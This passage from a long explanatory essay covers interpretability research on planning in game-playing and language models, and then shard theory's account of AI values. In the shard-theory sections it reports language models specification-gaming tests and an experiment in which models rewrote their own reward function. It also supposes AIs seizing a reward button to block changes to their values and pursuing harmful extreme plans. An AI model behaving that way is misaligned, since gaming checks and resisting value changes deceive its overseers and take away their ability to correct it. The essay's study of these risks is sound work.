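Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, OthelloGPT, only on such lists. It learned to predict legal moves almost perfectly. To see whether it also kept track of the board, they trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to predict the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) recounts that the probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% for probes of an untrained network.

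However, a powerful probe might work out the board by itself from a record of the moves. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says she was unimpressed for this reason until Neel Nanda and colleagues got much simpler probes to work. Their probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. When the team edited the network's internal board, its predicted moves changed to suit the edited position. These results show that OthelloGPT stores the board and uses it to predict moves.

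Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) found evidence that the network computes the board using many independent rules, each covering a small part of it, in an interim report titled *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. Under one rule, if a player has just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. This is often true, because the new disc may have captured that row, but not always. When the rule gets a square wrong, later layers usually correct it.

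The same team found similar specialisation in how the network chooses moves. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that can make a move legal, and individual neurons in three of the eight layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly. Switching off one such neuron lowered the probability of the matching move by only 1.5 percentage points on average, but barely affected other moves. The team could not rule out that the network had also learned a single compact algorithm.

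A follow-up by Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for rules. The researchers fitted a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board to each neuron. In the sixth layer (numbered 5 in the paper), this described 913 of 2,048 neurons well. They then switched off the neurons tied to one line of discs. Outside the centre of the board, this nearly eliminated the matching move in 7.7% of the positions where that line made it legal, compared with 0.8% of those where another line did. The rules therefore have a real and specific effect, but in most positions the network still gave the move a fair probability without them. Singh and colleagues infer that other mechanisms are also at work, and they mention circuits for flipping discs that don't consist of such rules.

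Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and compared their internal activity. After training on the full set of computer-generated games, every model's top choice of move was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. The models also represented the board so similarly that the researchers could align one model's activity with another's, in some cases with 99% accuracy and without paired examples to guide the match. They consider this much stronger evidence that language models learn the layout of the board than the earlier probes provided.

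It probably is, but that doesn't conflict with the interim report, because seven networks could all store an accurate board and still compute it with a mess of local rules. When Yuan and Søgaard asked for two moves at once, the error rate rose to between 3% and 6%, so the one-move score overstated how well the models grasped the game.

The design of a transformer may also favour local rules here. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move. A transformer can't easily do this, because the layers that work out the board after one move can't use their result to work out the board after the next. A commenter on the interim report therefore doubted that a neater algorithm would fit in OthelloGPT. If that is right, OthelloGPT's bag of heuristics may reflect the limits of an eight-layer model trained on a board game more than what networks generally learn.

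### Heuristics that no person uses

People don't subtract 68 from 226 by noticing that the answer lies between 150 and 180, has a 5 in the middle and ends in 8. Gradient descent, the process that repeatedly adjusts a network's connections to reduce the loss, produced the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. These rules happened to work, and the models did not copy them from anything people had written down. The training data came from people, but it constrained the models' answers much more than their method.

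When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from people. Its actual method, which had developed separately, used one path to approximate the sum and another to find the last digit. Many people have also memorised the table of single-digit sums that the model used, but schools don't teach the rest of its method.

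Mitchell suspects that people could not learn as many specific rules as a large network can. She thinks limited memory, speed and energy force people to form more abstract models, which also carry over better to new situations. This is a guess, but if she is right, it is harder to infer human-like behaviour from heuristics, because a huge collection of narrow rules could match human behaviour closely in familiar situations and differ greatly from it elsewhere.

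*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) cites an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version of OthelloGPT trained on real championship games. When two different openings led to the same board, the network could accept a move after one opening and reject it after the other. When the experimenters replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Learning from human games did not make the network fail in human ways, since a human champion would hardly forget the rules because an opponent played an odd move. The version trained on random legal games treated identical boards alike, although it too gave more probability to illegal moves late in the game, up to about 7%. The comparison between the two versions isn't clean, because there were only about 140,000 championship games and 20 million random ones.

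These experiments are also less relevant to planning than the word "heuristic" suggests. Column subtraction and the Clock algorithm are general procedures, but like the rules in the bag, they don't compare the outcomes of alternatives. If Kantamneni and Tegmark are entirely right, language models contain a more general procedure than Nikankin and colleagues believe, but are no closer to choosing plans by their results. Conversely, a bag of narrow rules could serve as the evaluator in a search, much as the four-in-a-row player scores a position by counting patterns.

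Nikankin and colleagues show that accuracy is poor evidence of a general method. Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right, apparently by using rules that each covered a small part of the problem. A model could likewise produce an ordinary-looking plan from many learned associations, without calculating its consequences. But a sum has one correct answer, which the model gives in a single token, and OthelloGPT learned only which moves are legal, not which ones win. Neither task trains a network to favor one outcome over another, unlike chess, where researchers have found signs of look-ahead.

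## Look-ahead inside the network

A chess network chooses a move by passing the position once through a fixed number of layers, which produce a probability for each legal move. A language model produces each token in the same way. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a sceptical argument that a system which spends the same time on every token can't reason in any principled way by itself. If that is right, a language model could plan only in the text it writes or with the help of other software.

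Evidence of planning within a single pass can mean three things. The network may represent a future move, which researchers can read from its internal activity. That representation may also drive the present choice, so that changing it changes the choice. Or the network may compare several futures and pick the move that leads to the best one, which would be search. A representation alone is weak evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a model that only counted upward in twos would have predictable future outputs without planning.

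### A chess network without its search

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero normally runs a tree search guided by a neural network. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. It has only 15 layers, yet its Lichess rating is above 2600. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so it tends to store information about a move on the squares the move involves.

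The researchers wanted positions where simple rules would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move, dropped those that a weaker version of the network could solve, and kept those that Leela solved. This left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. The rook move is the third move, counting both players.

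The researchers then used activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activity from the changed position into the original one, one square and one layer at a time, and measured how much this lowered the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square lowered them by an average of only 0.55, which would take 50% down to 37%. Leela's choice of the current move therefore depended on information stored on the square of a later move.

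One attention head seems to carry this information back from the third move's square to the first move's. Cutting only the link between those two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 links between squares together. A simple probe also predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe was only 15% accurate on a network with random connections, so the probe wasn't working out the answer by itself.

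These results establish look-ahead in hard puzzles, many of which begin with a sacrifice. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether Leela compares several lines.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to later moves. He found that the network contained information about the fifth and seventh moves, although probes for the seventh did only somewhat better than probes on a random network. He then collected 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves, between which the network split its probability about evenly. Disturbing the network's activations on the square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of starting the other line. One would expect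 this if the network weighs where each line leads, and it is the closest this work comes to showing search inside a single pass.

This evidence isn't conclusive, because two familiar patterns could compete in the same way without any comparison of results. Cruz cannot say whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. Patching also showed no significant direct effect from the opponent's replies when they landed on squares not shared with other moves, although a player calculating a line depends on those replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in such puzzles may simply be obvious. The mechanism is fairly general in that the same head carries information back from both the third and fifth moves, but that head matters most when checkmate is near, and another matters more when it is not. The network seems to contain something between a general search procedure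 and the collections of narrow rules that language models use for arithmetic.

### When caution outvotes the best move

A network may work out the best move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that each layer of Leela would choose if the later layers added nothing. In one puzzle with a forced checkmate, the early layers favoured greedy captures, a middle layer favoured a check, and the final output was the correct knight sacrifice. In many other puzzles, which the researchers call *forgotten puzzles*, a middle layer ranked the winning move first and the final output did not. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved, using much the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues.

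The look-ahead still worked in the forgotten puzzles. Patching and cutting the link in the attention head had similar effects to those in solved puzzles, and a probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But the late layers shifted probability away from attacking moves and toward moves that protected the network's own king or reduced the opponent's threats. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Leela's second output, which estimates the chance of winning, rated the position after the winning move above the one after the network's preferred move in 97% of cases.

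To test whether caution was the cause, Sandmann and colleagues found the direction of internal activity that made the network give more weight to the opponent's threats, then pushed the activity the opposite way in one late layer. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 it had previously failed and fail 129 it had previously solved, so the caution had sometimes helped.

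"Safe" here refers to a well-protected king, not to avoiding harm to people. But the result shows that finding a planner inside a network isn't enough to predict what the network will do. A language model might compute in its middle layers that relabelling expired meat would earn the shop the most, and still suggest a later closing time because a learned aversion has more influence on the output. Its plans would then be human-typical even though the model contained more than heuristics.

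Such protection could be weak. A single intervention in one layer removed most of it, and the full engine also recovered the winning moves when it had enough search outside the network. The caution was a mistake even by the standard of Leela's own training, which trains the network to match the results of a search. When the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the winning move 93% of its weight on average. More training on such positions would presumably remove the habit gradually. Sandmann and colleagues expect a similar habit to be harder to remove in a language model that learns from its own sampled answers, because training can strengthen a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it.

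### Why games are a favourable case

Planning also appears in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back. Bush and colleagues (2025) and Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), both cited by Sandmann and colleagues, found planning circuits in networks trained by reinforcement learning and showed that these circuits influence what the networks do.

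Games reward look-ahead much more consistently than text does. A careless push can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, and a chess move is good or bad because of what follows. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied learned by imitating the output of an earlier version's search. It apparently learned to do some look-ahead to match those results in one pass. A language model that imitates people who plan might do the same, as Krueger argued, but most of its training does little to reward looking far ahead.

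Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes to predict later tokens in ordinary text from the current activations of three large language models. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than guesses based on word frequency. Longer plans could be present in a form that simple probes miss, but these models do not seem to routinely represent the next sentence in advance.

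### Articles and rhymes

Some words can't be predicted well without considering a later one. The correct probability of the next token $x$ after a prompt $I$ is a sum over all the ways $s$ that the text might continue:

$$P(x\mid I)=\sum_s P(x\mid s)\,P(s\mid I)$$

Suppose the prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", and the text continues with "an accountant" 80% of the time and "a bookkeeper" 20% of the time. Then the model should give "an" a probability of 0.8, which it can hardly do without some information about the noun that follows.

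Hanna and Ameisen used sentences like this to test five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count something as planning only if it meets two conditions. In *forward planning*, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation shapes the preceding words so that the later word fits. The smallest models always produced "a", while the largest usually produced "an" correctly. The largest model contained components that represented "accountant", and switching such components off made "an" less likely. Strengthening them in medium-sized models corrected many of those models' mistakes.

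Rhyming requires planning further ahead. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Components for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had influenced the words before it. In 25 other poems, they activated components for a word they had chosen, such as "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

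Results from 2026 on other models are mixed. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. At the end of a poem's first line, they pushed the model toward a different rhyme. One poem's second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The push usually changed both the rhyme and some of the words before it, and they conclude that planning ahead for a rhyme is universal, even in small models.

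Ma and Rui's experiments suggest a more modest reading. Ma and Rui compared pairs of poems whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activity from one poem into the other. In Gemma-3-27B, copying the activity at the line break made the second line follow the new rhyme up to 63% of the time. This had almost no effect in the 13 other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, even though probes could often detect the rhyme at that point. Most of those models changed their rhyme only when the researchers altered the activity at the last word of the first line. They seem to look back at that word as they write instead of storing a plan at the line break. Maar and colleagues also intervened mostly at the last word, which is a bit like editing the first line of the poem.

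Maar and colleagues have better evidence from another test. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had each model fill in the missing word. All the models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line had been leading toward it. Hanna and Ameisen ran a stricter comparison on Qwen-3. When they steered the model toward a new rhyme, the line it wrote led to that rhyme no better than its original line did. They found forward planning in the larger models but no strong backward planning, only hints of it in short phrases such as "in the night". Planning several words ahead therefore looks real in Claude 3.5 Haiku and fairly well supported in a few Gemma models, but doubtful in many others. It generally grows with model size, so its weakness in a 14-billion-parameter model is little evidence about the largest models of late 2026.

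Even the planning in the rabbit poem is very different from outcome maximization. The model had two candidate words active at once because both fit the rhyme and the meaning, much as a human poet might consider them. None of these studies tested whether a language model compares the consequences of different actions within a forward pass.

### Why planning in language models looks weak

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that pretraining does too little to encourage planning. If a model predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an", so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. Reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs removes this correction, so they suggest it may create more pressure to plan.

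Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, think that models can already plan ahead but that a mismatch during use obscures this ability. Human writing differs subtly from what the model would write, so a human prompt leaves the model less certain about which continuation fits, and it relies on general expectations from training. As the model's own text accumulates, the uncertainty shrinks and the plan fits the prompt more closely. A plan read from the model's early activity would therefore predict later tokens badly, even if the model was following some plan at every step.

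The test used two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one experiment, each model produced 69 lists of 60 guesses at people's heights. As a list grew, the model's internal activity became a better predictor of the number eight tokens later. By the end, it accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in one model and almost all of it in the other. This fits the theory, but the models wrote at temperature 0, which often leads to repetitive text, and a repetitive list becomes predictable without any planning.

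In the other experiment, the models had to continue a list of 64 random numbers drawn around a hidden average. When that average was 10, Llama-3.1-8B's first number averaged about −2. When the researchers replaced the 64 numbers with ones the model itself had produced, its first number averaged about 9. But across seven hidden averages, Llama's first number moved significantly closer to the target in three cases and significantly further away in two, and Qwen-2.5-7B's never changed significantly. Yan and colleagues have tested the theory only on lists of numbers. If it also held for ordinary writing, tests that use short human prompts would understate how far ahead a model plans in the middle of its own long output.

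## Shard theory and values as context-triggered habits

The chess network Leela had found the winning move in many of the puzzles it failed, but a learned caution about its own king outweighed that move. Shard theory describes values in a similar way. An agent has many learned influences on its decisions, called *shards*, each of which becomes active in certain contexts and pushes the agent toward certain things. Such an agent could plan well without a single measure of success that all its plans serve.

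Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, and Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher, were the main developers of shard theory. In *Shard Theory* (2022), a series of twelve online essays, they and their colleagues used it to explain where human values come from and to argue about how to train AI.

### From a smile to a shard

*The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile. A person tells a joke, the friend smiles, and the smile activates the person's reward system. *Credit assignment* then picks out the thoughts that led to the reward, such as "tell a joke" or "go and see my friend", and makes them more likely in similar situations. Eventually the person develops a friendship shard, which pushes them to spend time with the friend whenever the friend is nearby.

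In an artificial network, credit assignment is a calculation. One of the simplest reinforcement learning methods changes the network's parameters $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the reward that followed, and $\eta$ sets the size of the change. Suppose a robot that sees litter either picks it up or drives past, with 50% probability each, and the network stores one adjustable score for each option. If the robot picks up the litter and receives a reward of 1, with $\eta$ also set to 1, the probability of picking up litter rises to 73%. A second such reward raises it to 82%. In a real network, the change also affects other situations that the network processes similarly, so one reward can strengthen a habit well beyond the situation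 in which the robot received it.

Shards can affect plans as well as immediate reactions. Turner imagines a boy who has just acquired shards for working hard and behaving well. When he arrives at school, his friends start talking about a video game. He predicts that he will daydream about it during maths if he stays, and the hard-work shard makes staying less attractive. So he brings up a homework problem and starts walking away. Shard theorists say shards "bid" on plans, a metaphor for raising or lowering the chance that the agent adopts one. The boy looks ahead, but he considers very few options and stops when he finds one that solves his problem.

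The theory uses "values" for things many people would call desires. A fondness for chocolate counts as a value, and so does a commitment to honesty.

### Reward as a reinforcer

Turner argues in the series that reward strengthens the computations that led to it and is not the optimization target. He is responding to some writers on AI risk who concluded that a trained agent would want reward for its own sake and would eventually seize whatever supplies it. Their conclusion drew on a common textbook description of reinforcement learning as learning to maximize reward.

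In the formula above, reward appears only as a multiplier on a change to the network, and nothing requires the litter robot to represent reward, let alone pursue it. If the robot never presses its own reward button, this method never strengthens button-pressing, even if a press would bring a thousand times the usual reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the most rewarding behaviour, but only under conditions that don't hold in the real world, where no sensible agent tries everything. Turner points out that cocaine would be extremely rewarding, but people can foresee what it would do to them and stay away from it.

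Selecting agents by their reward also doesn't determine what they pursue. Suppose an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. Training then equally favours agents that seek reward, agents that seek the goal and agents that seek red things. Turner uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

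This argument covers methods that adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as the formula does. Critics object that the most capable agents will instead predict the results of their actions and choose based on those predictions, as people do at least some of the time. If these agents predict reward, they argue, then reward really is what the agents optimize. Turner accepts this for AIXI, a theoretical agent that picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. For other systems, he suspects that what matters is how much of their computation goes into search when they choose an action.

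Even an agent with no interest in reward could have a reason to seize the button. Pope remarks that an AI would probably want control of it to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. So Turner's argument removes one motive for an extreme strategy, but not this one.

### Why shards would favour moderate plans

Turner contrasts two children whose mothers want them to work hard. One cares only about how his mother would rate his plans, while the other cares about working hard, and at first they behave alike. As the first child gets smarter, he realizes that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans that keep him near the teacher get slightly higher ratings. Much later, he discovers that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard would make his model of his mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The second child has no reason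 to look for such a pattern, since scribbling isn't hard work.

The first child suffers from the *optimizer's curse*. Every evaluator makes errors, so choosing the highest-rated plan tends to select one that is overrated. Suppose a shop's possible plans are all equally good, and a forecast of their profit has random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of £100. The highest-rated of three plans will be overrated by £85 on average, and the highest-rated of a million by £486. Errors of that size are tolerable, but a forecast can also have a few huge ones. If it vastly overrates one plan in a million, a planner that considers three plans will almost never find such a plan, while one that considers ten million almost certainly will, and will choose it.

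Turner doesn't expect better evaluators to solve this. He gives about a 5% chance that people will train an evaluator secure against an equally intelligent planner. He would prefer agents that care directly about what the evaluator was supposed to measure and use their evaluations as a rough guide for choosing among a handful of plans. For example, someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun isn't trying to find the plan that would produce the strongest possible feeling of "fun".

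Values also affect which plans come to mind. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Pope divided human values into a tendency to generate certain plans, which corresponds to a proposer, and a set of preferences among those plans, which corresponds to an evaluator. When people think about how to get somebody's mother out of a burning building, they think of the fire brigade rather than an explosion that throws her body clear, although the explosion would also get her out. On Pope's account, the plans people think of already respect much of what they care about before anyone compares the options.

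This makes the theory a good match for the shopkeeper who never considers relabelling expired meat. But a short list of plans isn't safe in itself. Three plans from an experienced swindler may all be frauds, so safety depends on what produces the candidates. Critics also expect training to turn the planning part of a capable agent into a good general-purpose optimizer, which would find any easy way to raise the score its values assign. Defenders reply that the agent learns which thoughts are useful. They argue, for example, that studying its own evaluations to see what would score highest doesn't help an agent earn money, so an agent with that goal should gradually stop having such thoughts.

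That reply seems reasonable for an evaluator inside the agent, but it is much weaker for an outside check, such as a software test. If the agent gets a reward for tricking the test during training, credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the trick.

Turner also argues that an agent which understands itself will avoid plans that would fool its own values. But the agent itself judges which plans are tricks, and it may think a plan is clever when its developers would call it an exploit. Turner accepts that someone could fool even the hard-working child by deliberately feeding him misleading information.

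A more basic limit is that an agent made of shards can still choose an extreme strategy. In another of Turner's examples, developers want an AI to produce bananas, but it secretly cares about fruit in general and kills everyone to make more of it. The theory predicts moderate plans only if the agent also has shards that oppose harm, and if those shards are active and strong enough when the harmful plan comes up.

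### The mouse and the cheese

The theory's best-known experiment studies a network that steers a mouse through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning on 100,000 randomly generated mazes, with cheese always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) credits the idea for such a task to Evan Hubinger, who proposed it in 2019 to produce this kind of failure on purpose.

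In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a project Turner supervised, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of the distances was the straight line from the fork to the cheese, which still helped predict the choice after the team accounted for path length.

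This result favours shard theory the most. An agent that simply wanted reward as soon as possible would care about how far it had to walk to the cheese, not the straight-line distance through walls. The effect, which Turner had proposed checking for before the project began, fits a pull toward cheese that grows stronger when cheese is close by in the image. But the network has no memory and builds up its view of the maze from small neighbouring patches, so it may just have more difficulty taking distant cheese into account.

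The team then looked inside the network for a representation of the cheese's location. About halfway through, the network's activity consists of 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 by 16 values. In 11 of them, high values appeared wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels mattered, the researchers replaced their values with the ones they had in another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had the cheese somewhere else, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

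They could also redirect the mouse by raising just one of 32,768 values, at the position where they wanted it to go. This often worked, though less well for targets far from the route to the top right. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the typical probability of each step along the direct route to the target averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

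In another test, the team recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese and subtracted the difference as the mouse moved. Over 100 mazes, the median probability of turning toward the cheese at the fork fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly went toward the corner instead. If the difference represented the strength of the network's motivation to reach the cheese, adding it should have made the mouse pursue the cheese more strongly, but adding it did almost nothing. The subtraction seems mainly to have hidden the cheese from the network. The 11 channels may likewise store the cheese's location rather than a motivation to reach it, in which case changing them redirects the mouse but reveals little about why it goes there.

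Later work complicates this account. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* suggests that the failure may come from specific channels that are unreliable in unfamiliar mazes, which would make it partly a failure of perception rather than a conflict between goals. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* examined a related agent and found no channels that specialised in particular targets, yet adding the same value at every position in one channel could completely redirect the agent. If shards exist in such a network, they needn't be separate parts that a researcher can find and remove.

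The maze results support the idea that reward can produce several context-dependent pulls instead of one consistent goal. Less encouragingly, the mouse often walked past the cheese to an empty corner because going there had worked in training. A network with 3.5 million parameters and five possible moves also can't reflect on its habits or change them, so the results don't answer the most serious objections to shard theory, which concern agents that can.

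### Whether shards would merge into a maximizer

Someone who could edit their own desires might keep a few large ambitions and delete the taste for sweets and the occasional wish for revenge. A capable AI might likewise delete most of its shards and end up with one or two simple goals, which it would then pursue without the restraint the other shards had provided. Shard theorists answer that an AI's existing shards would lead it to avoid removing them. A hard-working child who wants to stay hard-working, for example, avoids anything that would change this as he grows up.

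But this defence protects some shards much better than others. A shard that influences long-term plans can push against a plan to remove it, while a habit that activates only when there is expired meat on the counter will be inactive when the agent makes such a plan. Many ordinary human scruples may be habits of this kind.

In the AXRP interview, Pope is more hopeful about reflection. People want to remain good, but wouldn't mind a pill that made them better at programming in JavaScript than in Python. He attributes the difference partly to other people's approval and partly to what people endorse when they examine their own preferences. If an AI's scruples were among the things it endorsed, reflection would strengthen them.

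A related objection is that competing shards would gain by merging, even if none of them wanted to eliminate the others. Suppose an AI that runs a shop has one shard for profit and one for customers' trust, and each can block a plan. A plan that brings +10 profit and −2 trust fails, and so does a plan that brings −2 profit and +10 trust. If the AI adopted both, each shard would come out 8 ahead. The AI can collect all such gains by using a fixed exchange rate and accepting any plan for which

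$$w_1\,\Delta(\text{profit})+w_2\,\Delta(\text{trust})>0$$

An agent that always does this behaves as if it had a single goal, the weighted sum. With equal weights, it would also accept relabelling expired meat for +90 profit and −40 trust, which the trust shard used to block. That would leave trust down 32 overall, worse than if the shards had never merged. The trust shard would do better with three times the weight, because the AI would still adopt the two original plans but would reject relabelling, since 90 − 120 is negative. But with any fixed weight, a large enough profit outweighs the loss of trust. Here, relabelling would pass if it brought more than 120 in profit.

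Merging shards into a single goal doesn't have to produce a ruthless agent, since that goal can include scruples. But a scruple that was a flat refusal becomes one consideration that others can outweigh, and a powerful search is good at finding plans where they do. The argument also assumes that shards can foresee these trades and commit to them, though a shard is just an influence on decisions. People often live with conflicting desires for decades without settling how much of one they would give up for another. But they are far less able to rewrite themselves than a future AI might be, so their example doesn't show that such conflicts would be stable in an AI.

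These arguments provide no way to calculate which shards will form, how strong they will be or which will survive reflection. The theory is therefore hard to refute, and there is a limit to how much it can reassure us about a particular system.

### Genes and the comparison with people

Shard theory is appealing partly because humans seem to be evidence that reinforcement can produce decent, moderate agents. Pope thinks the best way to give AI human values is to copy, as far as possible, the process that forms them in people. He compares this to replicating a painting by painting it again. A photograph would match the image better, but a second painting could also match features nobody thought to measure, such as the texture of the brushstrokes.

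According to shard theory, most of the brain's circuits start out largely unstructured and learn from experience, and genes supply only fairly crude reward circuitry. Behaviour genetics seems to conflict with this. A 2015 meta-analysis of twin studies, covering 17,804 traits and more than 14 million pairs of twins, found an average heritability of 0.49, meaning that genetic differences account for about half of the variation between people. Political values are about 40% heritable. Heritability also tends to rise as people grow up, whereas one might expect it to fall if experience gradually built their values.

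Pope replies that shard theory concerns how genes influence values and doesn't predict any particular level of heritability. His rough guess was that genes explain about half of the variation. Genes might, for example, affect what a person finds rewarding. People with similar reward systems would then gradually choose similar friends, books and ways of life, which could explain why heritability rises with age. This is a fair reply to the heritability figures, but it gives human reward circuitry a larger role. If human decency depends on intricate rewards that evolution shaped, rewarding a model for passing tests will not necessarily produce anything like it.

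### Applying the theory to language models

*Shard Theory: An Overview* defines the theory as an account of how rewards shape the values of reinforcement learning agents. A base model learns by predicting text and never receives a reward, so the story of the friend's smile doesn't explain its dispositions. It may have context-dependent habits that resemble human ones, but it would have acquired them from descriptions of what people did.

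Pope argues that the brain and a language model both get most of their abilities from prediction, the brain by predicting sensory signals and the model by predicting text, and that a little reinforcement learning then directs those abilities. He and Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, later made a broader case for optimism. His comparison fits the language models of 2023 better than those of 2026, though, because recent gains have come increasingly from post-training. As a model goes through more reinforcement learning, shard theory's account of learning applies to it better, but its shards need not resemble human habits as closely.

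Turner and others later applied the method of subtracting activity to language models, steering GPT-2 and Llama 2 by adding similar differences to their internal activity. This shows that simple internal changes can shift a language model's behavior, but not that rewards created its tendencies.

Language models have also led Turner to withdraw one of his original arguments. He had reasoned that an agent early in reinforcement learning knows nothing about reward, so training can't strengthen thoughts about it. But a language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. It has also read that clever AIs try to maximize reward, and it may come to see itself as one of them. Turner now considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously. He would concede that he was wrong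 if a system reliably tried to influence the reward signal itself, choosing reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings, without training or instruction designed to make it do so.

In an Anthropic experiment that gradually led models toward rewriting their own reward function, the models did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this in his favour. But he also says that language models often cheat in other ways, such as writing the expected answers to a test into a program that should have computed them. He calls this *specification gaming* and says that his 2022 argument was never about it. The distinction is real, since a model can cheat on a test without caring about reward. But cheating on the test is still an extreme strategy, so models could choose extreme strategies even if Turner is entirely right about reward.

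## Human-like characters and the optimistic argument built on them

Pope's optimism has grounds besides shard theory. In 2023 he wrote a long reply to a podcast interview where Yudkowsky argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance at about 5%, partly because he thought the AI systems people actually build would be much more like humans than Yudkowsky expected.

### Why AI might resemble people

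Yudkowsky pictured all possible minds as a giant sphere with humanity in one tiny corner, so a new mind would probably be alien. Pope replied that only a few ways of building a capable mind work in practice, and that these have a lot in common with the brain. The training data narrows the range further, since most of it is human writing.

They also disagree about what evolution implies for AI training. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet people use contraception, and Yudkowsky takes this as a warning that training for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Pope thinks the comparison fails. He argues that evolution could only shape how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding, and that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to value. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, and a network trained on human writing already has concepts of honesty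 and harm. Pope explains the human taste for ice cream by saying that people ate it, found it rewarding and wanted more. He therefore advises against rewarding an AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, and tests that a model can trick make it harder.

Yudkowsky also said it would be hard to get an AI even to copy a strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope answers that training instils a tendency roughly in proportion to the number of examples of it in the data. Nobody has ever copied a strawberry this way, but people have written a great deal about helping others and behaving decently, so it should be much easier to train a broadly decent assistant and then ask it to work on the strawberry.

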